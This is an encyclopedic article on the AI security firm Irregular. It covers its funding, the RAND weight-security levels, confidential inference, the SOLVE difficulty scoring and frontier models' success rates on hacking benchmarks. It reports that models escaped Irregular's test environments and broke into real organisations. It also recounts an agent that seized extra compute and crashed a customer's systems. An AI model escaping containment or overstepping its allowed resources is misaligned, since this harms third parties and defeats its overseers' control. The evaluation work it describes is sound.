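# Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and its work on frontier AI security

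## What Irregular is, who pays for its work and where it publishes

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well advanced AI models can attack computer systems and designs ways to protect the models from theft. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in November 2023 as Pattern Labs. They announced its current name and $80 million in venture funding on 17 September 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and hire Irregular to examine new models, often before release. The company drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when models reached the internet from its test environments and broke into real organisations.

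### What the company does

The company announced its new name in the statement *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which describes a platform for running controlled simulations on frontier models, meaning AI models at least as capable as the most advanced models of their time. The simulations measure how much a model could help someone attack computers and how well the model resists attacks on itself.

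The second concern includes theft of the model weights, the very large file of numbers that encodes everything a trained model has learned to do. Copying the file is far quicker and cheaper than training the model, which takes months and a great deal of money. Whoever copies it can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Irregular's staff worked on this problem with the research institute RAND, in a report on securing weights, and with Anthropic, in a paper on running models inside protected hardware.

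A thief can also get much of a model's value without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Nevo described the method in *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*, a friendly Ynetnews profile from late 2025. Attackers use thousands of accounts to ask the model large numbers of legitimate-looking questions, then train their own model on the replies. He said that the company had discussed the danger since its founding and that people laughed at the idea until the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. Ynetnews credits Irregular with being the first to see the problem, but its only source for this is the founders.

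Most of Irregular's published work concerns models' ability to carry out attacks. In this work it is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's model. It usually uses capture-the-flag exercises, which security professionals were using to train and compete long before language models existed. In an invented example, the evaluator sets up three simulated computers belonging to a fictional firm. It places a text file containing a random string, the flag, on one of them, in a folder that only the administrator can open. The model gets a command line on a different machine and an instruction to find the string. It might scan the network, notice that a web server runs outdated software, use a known flaw to get in, find a password in a settings file and use it to open the folder. If it returns the right string, it has solved the exercise, so nobody needs to judge whether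 the break-in was convincing. The evaluator might run the exercise ten times and find that the model succeeds in four.

The developer may then publish that result in the model's system card, the document where it reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Unless the developer adds more detail, readers learn that the model solved the exercise in four of ten attempts, but not what the network looked like or where the other six attempts went wrong.

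Real tests are larger. Irregular's staff run them over days or weeks, the New York Times reporter Frenkel wrote in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (August 2026). They tell the model that it is in a safe environment, often without an internet connection, and that it should do whatever the goal requires. Some tasks are impossible by design, and the staff then score the techniques the model tries. Developers also switch off a model's safeguards for this kind of test, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), to measure its raw ability, since a refusal to attack reveals little about whether the model could.

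### Founders and growth

Lahav, the chief executive, served in Unit 81, a part of Israeli military intelligence. He later worked in AI research at IBM, where he helped develop Debater, a system that argued with human opponents. His research appeared on the cover of *Nature*. Nevo, the chief technology officer, spent twelve years in Unit 8200, another intelligence unit, where he headed cyber sections. He later founded Neowize, an AI start-up that he sold to Oddity, and set up a research team at Google that spots wildfires in satellite data. The two met through competitive debating, in which Nevo has won a world championship.

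Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) both say the company started in 2023, and Ynetnews gives the month as November. The company kept a low profile for almost two years under its original name, Pattern Labs. Lahav explained the new name by saying that "irregular times" require irregular companies.

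Irregular remains small. Calcalist counted 25 employees in September 2025, most of them in Israel. Frenkel counted about 45 in August 2026, and Nevo 50 a month later. Separate research projects have grown into a product, Voyager, which connects to a developer's systems and runs simulated attacks there while a model is in development.

### Investors and valuation

Irregular raised the $80 million in two rounds a few weeks apart. According to Calcalist, Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, invested $30 million and then joined a second round of about $50 million with Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and several individuals, including Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the security company Wiz. WSGR, the law firm that advised Irregular on the deal, describes the money as seed and Series A funding, the first two stages at which a start-up normally sells shares. The $450 million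 valuation usually given for the company at that time comes from a Forbes headline that Irregular reposted, *Anthropic And OpenAI Pay This $450 Million Startup* (2025).

On 23 September 2026, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier. The Israeli newspaper added that the round was not final, that the amount could change and that Irregular had not answered its questions. No report of the round closing seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the $1.5 billion is a valuation under negotiation. The figure is still telling because the talks came after two months of news about the break-ins.

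These sums reflect expected growth far more than present income, and investors are betting that ordinary companies will soon need what only AI developers need today. Ynetnews called Irregular profitable, with revenue in the millions of dollars a year. Nevo told the newspaper that fewer than 20 organisations in the world have the problems his company works on, but that 200 will have them later and eventually 20,000.

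Praise from Irregular's investors is weak evidence of the quality of its work. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* calls the company "an indispensable partner in the race toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), but Sequoia profits if others agree. In 2026 Irregular announced that it had been named to the Forbes AI 50 Brink List of 20 promising start-ups. This is also weak evidence, because Forbes drew up the list in partnership with Sequoia and another investment firm.

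Sequoia's post also claims that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 cites Irregular's evaluations. This cannot be right as it stands, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, eight months before Irregular existed. The press release from Irregular (2025) has the odd phrase "GPT-4 o3, o4 mini and GPT-5", while the company's launch statement names only o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. The most likely explanation is a drafting error, which SiliconANGLE then repeated as fact.

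### Customers

Most of Irregular's revenue comes from the developers whose models it tests. Ynetnews reported that its main sources of income are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that governments, including the United Kingdom and the European Union, also pay it.

The start dates are less certain. A Forbes post from September 2025, which survives in a copy on the site Gondola, dates the work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to 2023, which would mean it began within weeks of the founding. This evidence is thin, but it fits Lahav's account to Ynetnews of going within weeks from writing memos with contacts at the labs to having a place in the labs' work plans. Irregular's *Publications*, the company's own list of posts, gives firmer dates. It lists an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and one of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that April. According to the list, OpenAI's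 system card refers to the second evaluation. Work on GPT-5 followed in August.

In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular, and the founders told Calcalist the same month that they had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet in a September 2026 interview for Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that the company had deepened its work with the leading labs and that "Google and OpenAI have become our clients". Taken literally, this makes both of them recent customers. Nevo may have meant larger contracts, or a relationship with Google beyond its DeepMind division, or the English version may have lost a nuance. His remark therefore does not reliably show when either company became a client.

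Irregular's 2025 launch material does not list Meta as a client, but its later announcement about the Forbes list does, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and government agencies in Europe and the United States. The full client list is not public. When a reporter asked in the summer of 2026 whether the test failures had affected any other clients, a spokesperson declined to go into detail, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Confidentiality agreements also limit what the founders can say about particular models. Lahav cited them when Ynetnews asked whether Irregular had tested GPT-5.1, although he spoke freely about GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

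Like other outside evaluators, Irregular has an incentive to please the developers whose models it tests. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", one interviewee said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He gave the same reason for the short testing windows and limited access that evaluators complain about. Irregular also depends on developers for most of its income. Nevo told Globes that the company now helps to train its customers' models to be safer and improves their defensive abilities, which gives it a stake in how those models score. None of this shows that Irregular has ever shaded a result, and a customer that wants to know what its model can do has reason to want an accurate answer. But it is a reason to ask who paid for any given test and who decided which results to publish.

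### Where the work appears

Irregular publishes most often on its own website, which listed almost forty research items by mid-2026. The early ones deal with method. Three posts from October 2024 explain how to design a good set of tests, and one from February 2025 introduced SOLVE, a scheme for scoring how hard a challenge is. Posts about individual models became common from 2025 onwards. The three newest on the home page in July 2026 assess GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. Such a post does not prove that the model's developer was a customer. For example, GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is on none of the customer lists Irregular has published.

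Irregular has published longer studies, such as the RAND report and the Anthropic white paper, jointly with other organisations. A looser collaboration was a paper on the cyberattack capabilities of AI by Google DeepMind researchers, who used Irregular's platform. Staff also give talks about their work. Yoni Rozenshein explained the company's approach at the BlueHat IL security conference in 2024, and Lahav spoke to the European Commission's AI Office on 28 April 2025 (Irregular, *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office*, 2025). The AI Office was then working out how to assess risks from general-purpose models, so the audience included people who would write the criteria for tests like Irregular's.

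Irregular's most influential results tend to appear in its customers' system cards, where the developer decides how much to report and how to word it. Irregular often publishes its own post as well. Its post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, explains how SOLVE sorted the challenges by difficulty. An outsider learns more from reading the card and the post together than from either alone, but both companies have an interest in how the results are presented.

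Anyone can read the posts, joint studies and system cards in full for free. Irregular calls part of the evaluation suite behind them private, with good reason, since a model that has seen the exercises in its training data could pass them from memory. But this also means outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. An exception is SOLVE, an open standard that others can apply to their own challenges. After the break-ins, the company also promised an open white paper on how to run evaluations securely, but The Record noted that it gave no publication date.

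Some of Irregular's work is not published. Lahav told Ynetnews that one customer had urgently called the company to the United States after an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, brought down the customer's internal systems. The agent had been assigned a defensive security task but lacked the computing power to do it. It first tried to obtain more, then overloaded other processes until they crashed, apparently to free up the computing power they were using. Lahav did not name the customer, and his is the only available account of the incident.

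## Protecting model weights: the RAND report and confidential inference, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the year he co-founded the company, Lahav was also studying the theft of model weights with RAND. RAND published an interim report that year and the final one in May 2024. The final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes how someone might steal a frontier model's weights, which attackers could do it and what a developer would need to do to stop them. The lead author is Sella Nevo of RAND, not Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder. Lahav was the only one of the six authors from Pattern Labs. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, though Lahav's company stood to benefit if developers spent more on security.

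The authors concentrated on weights partly because a thief avoids the cost of training. They cite estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize, because the file runs to terabytes and most people who work with a model never need to read the file itself.

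### How the authors rated attacks and attackers

The RAND report draws on published material and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from companies that build frontier models. It lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. The researchers included most of them because they found a real case of the attack working. They included a few without public evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or because several experts said it had happened.

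The vectors fall into nine groups. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data and networks (such as wiretaps), physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Strong security against one group does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

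The RAND report then sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems able to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo put the total at 167 measures. The table gives a few typical ones.

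| Attackers | Size of the operation | Level | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
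| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Access only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | SL4 | Protected hardware for weights in use, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
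| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network except for models in production use, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers |

OC3, the most mixed class, includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money but starts with access to the systems. "Securing AI Model Weights" groups them because guarding against either takes a similar investment. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most of them.

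The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts reviewed draft scores, gave corrections and could argue with one another in workshops.

One of the vectors is finding and exploiting individual zero-days, which are software flaws that have no fix because the maker and the wider security community don't know about them. Its scores from OC1 to OC5 are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. An amateur with a few days and $1,000 (OC1) has at most a 20% chance of success, a capable professional with several weeks (OC2) has 20% to 40%, and a ten-person criminal team (OC3) has 60% to 80%. Both classes of state attacker (OC4 and OC5) exceed 80%, so this row doesn't show how much stronger OC5 is than OC4. The next row, for attackers with a large supply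 of zero-days, does show a difference, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The scores also determine where each defence starts: at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it counters. Defences against individual zero-days therefore start at SL2, and defences against a large supply of them at SL3. The authors then adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts, partly because defences interact and any single one may fail.

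These percentages apply to one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success means a useful step towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. Repeated attempts raise the odds. If five professionals each had an independent 30% chance of exploiting a zero-day, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 83%.

Nine vectors in the table score 1 for every class below OC4, which makes them realistic only for states. (The number is eight in the report's main text and "about a dozen" in its summary.) The nine include placing an agent in the company as a job candidate, which scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, and an armed break-in, which scores 2 and 4. States may also have methods that nobody else knows about. In the 2025 talk, Sella Nevo gave the example of reading information from the electromagnetic radiation that computers give off. A researcher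 published the technique in 1985, but Nevo said that governments had used it since the Second World War.

### Recommendations and limits

The RAND report recommended eight urgent measures and estimated that developers could put most of them in place within about a year. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and harden the software staff use to work with the weights. It also advised them to watch for malicious insiders and hire outside specialists to attack their systems as a real adversary would. Experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen authorised people, while others thought so drastic a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

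According to RAND (2024), SL5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible", and no one could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. RAND expected that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, and others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

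The scores are expert judgements, since nobody has measured how often these attacks succeed. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the report describes each score as a rough centre of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but agreed much less about state attackers, where the stakes are highest and most operations stay secret. The report therefore warns that it may underestimate the threat.

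The report also excludes models whose weights are public, because guarding a particular copy achieves nothing once anyone can download the model. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview with Lahav and Sella Nevo, makes the same point. The report does not cover the poisoning of training data, or misuse of a model through its normal interface unless that interface helps someone copy the model.

### Objections to the levels and their later use

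One critic with a background in formal security work raised a more basic objection to numbered levels, arguing that documents of this kind tend to equate security with enforcing a policy. A company could enforce every rule and still lose its weights through a gap in the rules. The critic added that no system is completely secure against a state. A defender of the levels replied that SL5 is a weaker standard, under which a top-priority state operation would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The critic considered even that unrealistic for a file in regular use, and predicted that companies would refuse the strictest measures or adopt inadequate substitutes and call them equivalent.

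The reply is a fair reading of SL5, but the percentages and the two-year period come from the defender, not from Nevo and colleagues. Nevo and colleagues also say that their lists are not a standard and should inform a security team's judgement without replacing it, which answers part of the complaint about policy. The worry about substitutes is harder to dismiss. The SL5 list includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", although a network with any external connection is not completely isolated. Isolation is also easy to get wrong in practice, as Irregular found in 2026 when models reached the internet from its own test environments.

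The experts interviewed for the report were just as divided. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND has since extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five matching levels and lists 44 attack vectors. Since an insight can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, the main remedy it proposes is to divide knowledge so that few people know everything. It keeps the 2024 levels for weights and suggests that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights.

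Sella Nevo told the 2025 audience that the levels also let policymakers without technical training negotiate with developers. They could tell a developer at SL3 that it needed to reach SL5, the level Nevo associated with security against China, without having to specify the measures. The levels suit this use because developers had already published voluntary policies that tie stronger security to more dangerous models, but those policies lacked concrete plans for achieving that security.

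Developers' progress is less clear. In the same talk, Sella Nevo said that they had not sufficiently addressed many of the report's warnings. He mentioned OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had copied its models through distillation, and a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack software that let attackers run code on the server holding the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more positive about the lower levels for insights. They think most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for those levels, but that levels 4 and 5 might require government help.

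These general assessments do not place any particular developer at a level. Assigning one would be difficult because the levels are defined by which attackers the security would stop. An auditor can check that a company has two independent layers of security but cannot verify in advance that they would stop a crime syndicate. Lahav said in the talk that many developers were worried about the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5, and that only preliminary estimates existed.

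### Running a model inside protected hardware

The experts interviewed for the RAND report overwhelmingly agreed on one next step, confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a model cannot yet run at a useful speed on encrypted numbers, so its weights have to be readable somewhere. In June 2025, Irregular (then Pattern Labs) and its customer Anthropic published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a design for keeping the place where weights are readable as small as possible during inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

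The design relies on an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. The design is meant for three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, the user and the cloud company whose machines run the model. In the most complete version of the design, a request works as follows.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key management system, which allows decryption only under set conditions. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
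2. A cloud server starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights. The hardware calculates digital fingerprints of the enclave's program and start-up process, then signs them. The signed record, called an attestation document, also contains a temporary public key belonging to the enclave.
3. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave then decrypts the weights.
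4. The user's software checks the attestation document too, encrypts the prompt for the enclave and sends it. The cloud server passes the prompt along but cannot read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

A simpler version lets the cloud company decrypt the prompt before it reaches the enclave. This still protects the weights, but the cloud company can read the conversation.

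Large models do most of their calculations on separate chips, usually graphics processors, so the protection has to extend to them. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can form their own enclave and decrypt the data inside it. With other chips, the main processor's enclave takes exclusive control of them and sends them unencrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is "not airtight".

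Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. An enclave built by the model's owner might secretly copy prompts, and one built by the cloud company might leak the weights. The white paper therefore recommends sharing the source code with everyone involved and using a build process that produces exactly the same result each time. Each party can then build the program and check that its fingerprint matches that of the program running in the enclave.

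Where the key is stored matters as much. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key management system, but an attacker who took over the model owner's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. For SL4 and SL5, the RAND report requires a key that the enclave generates and never releases. This is hard to build because some current enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

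Other risks remain even when the key is safe. The hardware may have flaws, or a supplier may have tampered with it. Attackers may infer secrets from side effects such as memory timing, exploit a bug in the enclave's program, or slip malicious code into it during development. They can also restart a retired enclave with a known flaw if nobody has revoked its permission to decrypt. A thief might also store the encrypted weights until someone breaks the encryption.

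The white paper assumes that an attacker already controls everything outside the enclave. It does not go through RAND's 38 vectors, but its assumptions show which ones the design would block. Wiretaps and copies stolen from the storage that serves the model would yield only encrypted data. A zero-day in the server's operating system would no longer expose the weights, and the cloud company's staff could not read them as long as the company did not control the key. These protections cover the theft of weights during inference and depend on the enclave working as intended.

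The design does not completely eliminate any group of attack vectors. Attackers can still exploit a zero-day inside the enclave or use a malicious prompt to exploit a bug there. They can also bribe an insider who can change the key's access rules, and supplier attacks can shift to the chips or the tools that build the enclave's program. Distillation still works because it uses the answers that the model is supposed to give. The design also does not protect unencrypted weights left over from training or stored in an insecure backup. A developer that adopted it would stop attackers from reaching the weights through much of the cloud server but would still need most of RAND's other measures.

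Irregular presented the white paper as a step towards deploying models "with cryptographic security guarantees". This slightly overstates the role of cryptography, because the guarantees also depend on chip makers, cloud companies and the people who write the enclave's program. The white paper offers design principles rather than a working product. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system of this kind, describes it as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. By then Apple was already running a comparable service, Private Cloud Compute. The online essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027.

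## Testing how well models can attack computer systems, 2024 to 2026

The better a model is at breaking into computers, the more harm a thief or a malicious customer could do with it. In October 2024, Irregular set out the attack skills it wanted to test. By September 2026, it had moved from testing models on small exercises with planted flaws to having them attack current commercial software. It judged in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, but in September 2026 it concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

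### How an evaluation is built

Irregular's basic suite has three kinds of challenge. In vulnerability challenges, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in software. Irregular designs these to exclude shortcuts, such as logging in with a stolen password. In evasion challenges, the model has to complete a task while software monitors for signs of an intruder. In network challenges, the model has to explore a simulated network of devices, plan an attack and change the plan when something fails.

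The model gets a goal, tools, a description of the environment and a limited number of turns. A run succeeds if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or the model's answer. Irregular writes most of the challenges.

A model can approach a challenge differently each time, so testers repeat every challenge. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical pre-release test involves thousands of runs or more, usually including runs of a second model for comparison. The company normally has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results.

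Those results come in two forms: the number of challenges a model solved at least once, and its average success rate across all attempts. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that the model solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 26%. If that average weights each scenario equally, GPT-5.5's success rate on the seven it solved averaged about 41%.

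If an attacker can retry unnoticed, the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the success rate per attempt. A model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But if one failure would alert the defenders, the 10% is the better guide. In December 2025 Irregular added a third measure, expected cost per success, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be worth paying for. If an attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $200 on average, which is cheap if the stolen data sells for thousands.

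### Grading difficulty with SOLVE

Irregular sorts its challenges into five grades based on SOLVE, its scoring scheme: strawman (a check that the model can follow simple instructions), easy, medium, hard and expert. Difficulty labels assigned by challenge authors are hard to compare between sources, and holding a competition to see how many people solve each challenge is expensive. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* proposes a cheaper method, in which someone who knows the solution answers a fixed set of questions and a formula turns the answers into a score.

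The evaluator scores the whole challenge, because the same flaw is easier to exploit with a hint or access to the source code. The evaluator rates four components from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. The overall score stays close to the highest of the four, so a challenge whose flaw is simple to exploit but hidden in 50,000 lines of code can still score high. Challenges that score below 4 are easy enough for a newcomer to security research, those from 4 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are hard, and those at 9 or above require top skills.

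Irregular checked the SOLVE scoring scheme against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. SOLVE scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on a logarithmic scale). These two measures explained 88% of the variation in each other, so SOLVE did nearly as well as could be expected. But the sample is small, and Irregular both chose the challenges and scored them.

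This version of SOLVE applies only when the solver can read the code, and it explicitly excludes network simulations. But Irregular described SOLVE as the basis for grading its whole set of challenges, including those on networks and evasion. The grades for those challenges must therefore depend partly on some other judgement.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from 2026, extends the scheme to complete attacks. It adds scores for reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Its worked example is a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

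1. The evaluator scores each step from 0 to 10 on every capability except planning, using reference tables. In the table for the scope of reconnaissance, scanning one known address scores 1, and a hardened target that actively hides itself scores 10.
2. A formula combines the scores within each step: ln(e^a + e^b + … − (n − 1)), where a, b and so on are the n scores. It converts each score into an amount of difficulty, adds the amounts and converts the total back. The subtraction stops capabilities with a score of zero from adding anything. Scores of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7.
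3. The same formula combines the ten steps. The hardest is moving to a second computer with stolen credentials, at 3.4. Collecting data from the first computer and sending it out scores 3.0. Collecting data from the second scores only 0.8, most of it for the need to stay hidden.
4. The evaluator divides the planning score, here 4.2, by 5 and adds the result. The total is 5.4.

Without the 0.84 points for planning, the ten steps total about 4.6. Each step is therefore easy by itself, but the whole operation has medium difficulty. Irregular recommends reading the individual step scores alongside the total, because two attacks with the same total can require very different skills.

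Irregular says that leading AI developers have used SOLVE for 18 months. SiliconANGLE reports that its users include the UK government and Anthropic, and that Anthropic used it to assess Claude 4. Neither the UK government nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed this publicly. SiliconANGLE probably took the claim from Irregular's press release, along with the mistaken mention of GPT-4 in the same sentence.

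### Google DeepMind's study of attack costs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind used Irregular's challenges to study how AI might change the cost of a cyberattack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that a score on a hacking exercise does not tell defenders where to spend their money. They proposed identifying which expensive stages of an attack AI could make cheap. For instance, finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, and that expense has prevented many people from carrying out attacks.

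For their evaluation framework, Google DeepMind researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They used incident data and a study of experts to identify the stages that take the most resources for attackers. To test a model on those stages, they ran 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs' library, using both their own agent software and Pattern Labs'. Pattern Labs also supplied the platform.

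The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 30 turns per challenge and could enter one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both strawman challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at staying hidden, 30% at writing malicious software, 11% at reconnaissance and 6% at exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, but that existing tests put too little emphasis on stealth, where the model did best.

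The study only partly answers its question about cost. Its framework calls for measures such as the time an attacker saves, but the detailed results are success rates, and the chart of potential savings is an interpretation of those rates.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In Google DeepMind's study, the model was better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. Irregular's tests of OpenAI models showed the same pattern in early 2025, but a year later the models were better at exploiting flaws. The table gives average success rates. The figures up to GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system cards, and the last two rows come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the two newest models.

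| Model | Results published | Network | Vulnerability | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The 2025 cards also break the results down by difficulty. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones, while o4-mini solved 14 and 9. Neither solved any of the four hard ones. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium and none of the four hard. After each round, Pattern Labs concluded that the tested models would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

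These early models often failed through poor judgement. Irregular saw o3 and o4-mini find a key piece of information and then ignore it. Irregular wrote that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but did not pursue it, in some cases because it did not believe the approach would work.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a network challenge that GPT-5 solved after o3 had failed it. The flag was on a computer that regularly contacted a server. GPT-5 first attacked the computer directly, without success. It then found the computer's activity logs on an unprotected storage device and worked out how the two machines identified each other. Finally, it impersonated the server, and the computer sent it the flag.

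The figures in the table are not strictly comparable because Irregular used 36 graded challenges for o3 and for GPT-5 but 22 for Astra. A change in the set of challenges may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol appears weaker than GPT-5.5, but it probably cannot explain a rise from 29% to 100%.

Performance on evasion challenges hardly changed in 17 months. Astra averaged 100% on the other two kinds of challenge, so the two it never solved must both be evasion challenges. Impossible tasks alone cannot explain the plateau, because GPT-5.5 solved every challenge in its set at least once. Irregular gives no explanation, and outsiders cannot look for one without seeing the challenges.

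Irregular introduced CyScenarioBench in December 2025, partly because a suite on which new models score 100% can't show which of them is stronger. The benchmark tests whether models can carry out whole attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The average success rate was 9% for GPT-5.4, 26% for GPT-5.5, 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra, which solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. Irregular announced in June 2026 that Anthropic had also used the benchmark to test Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

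Irregular's conclusions changed along with the scores. It found that GPT-5.5 significantly helped novices and moderately skilled attackers and could even assist experts, though weak stealth still limited its use in real attacks.

### Attacks on real software

CyScenarioBench uses simulated targets, while Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer benchmark built from real systems. Tests that use planted or documented flaws can be repeated exactly, but they cover only attacks that somebody already knows about. Searching for new flaws in deployed systems avoids that limit, but the results depend on luck and on the choice of target. FrontierCyber puts current hardware and software in a controlled environment and gives the model a goal that testers can verify, with no planted flaw and no set way to reach the goal.

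Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, while Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenges in the top grade, elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the grades do not reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for a model. One likely reason is that nobody knows in advance which flaw the model will use. SOLVE cannot score a challenge that requires finding an unknown flaw, and Irregular had warned that difficulty might differ between people and models.

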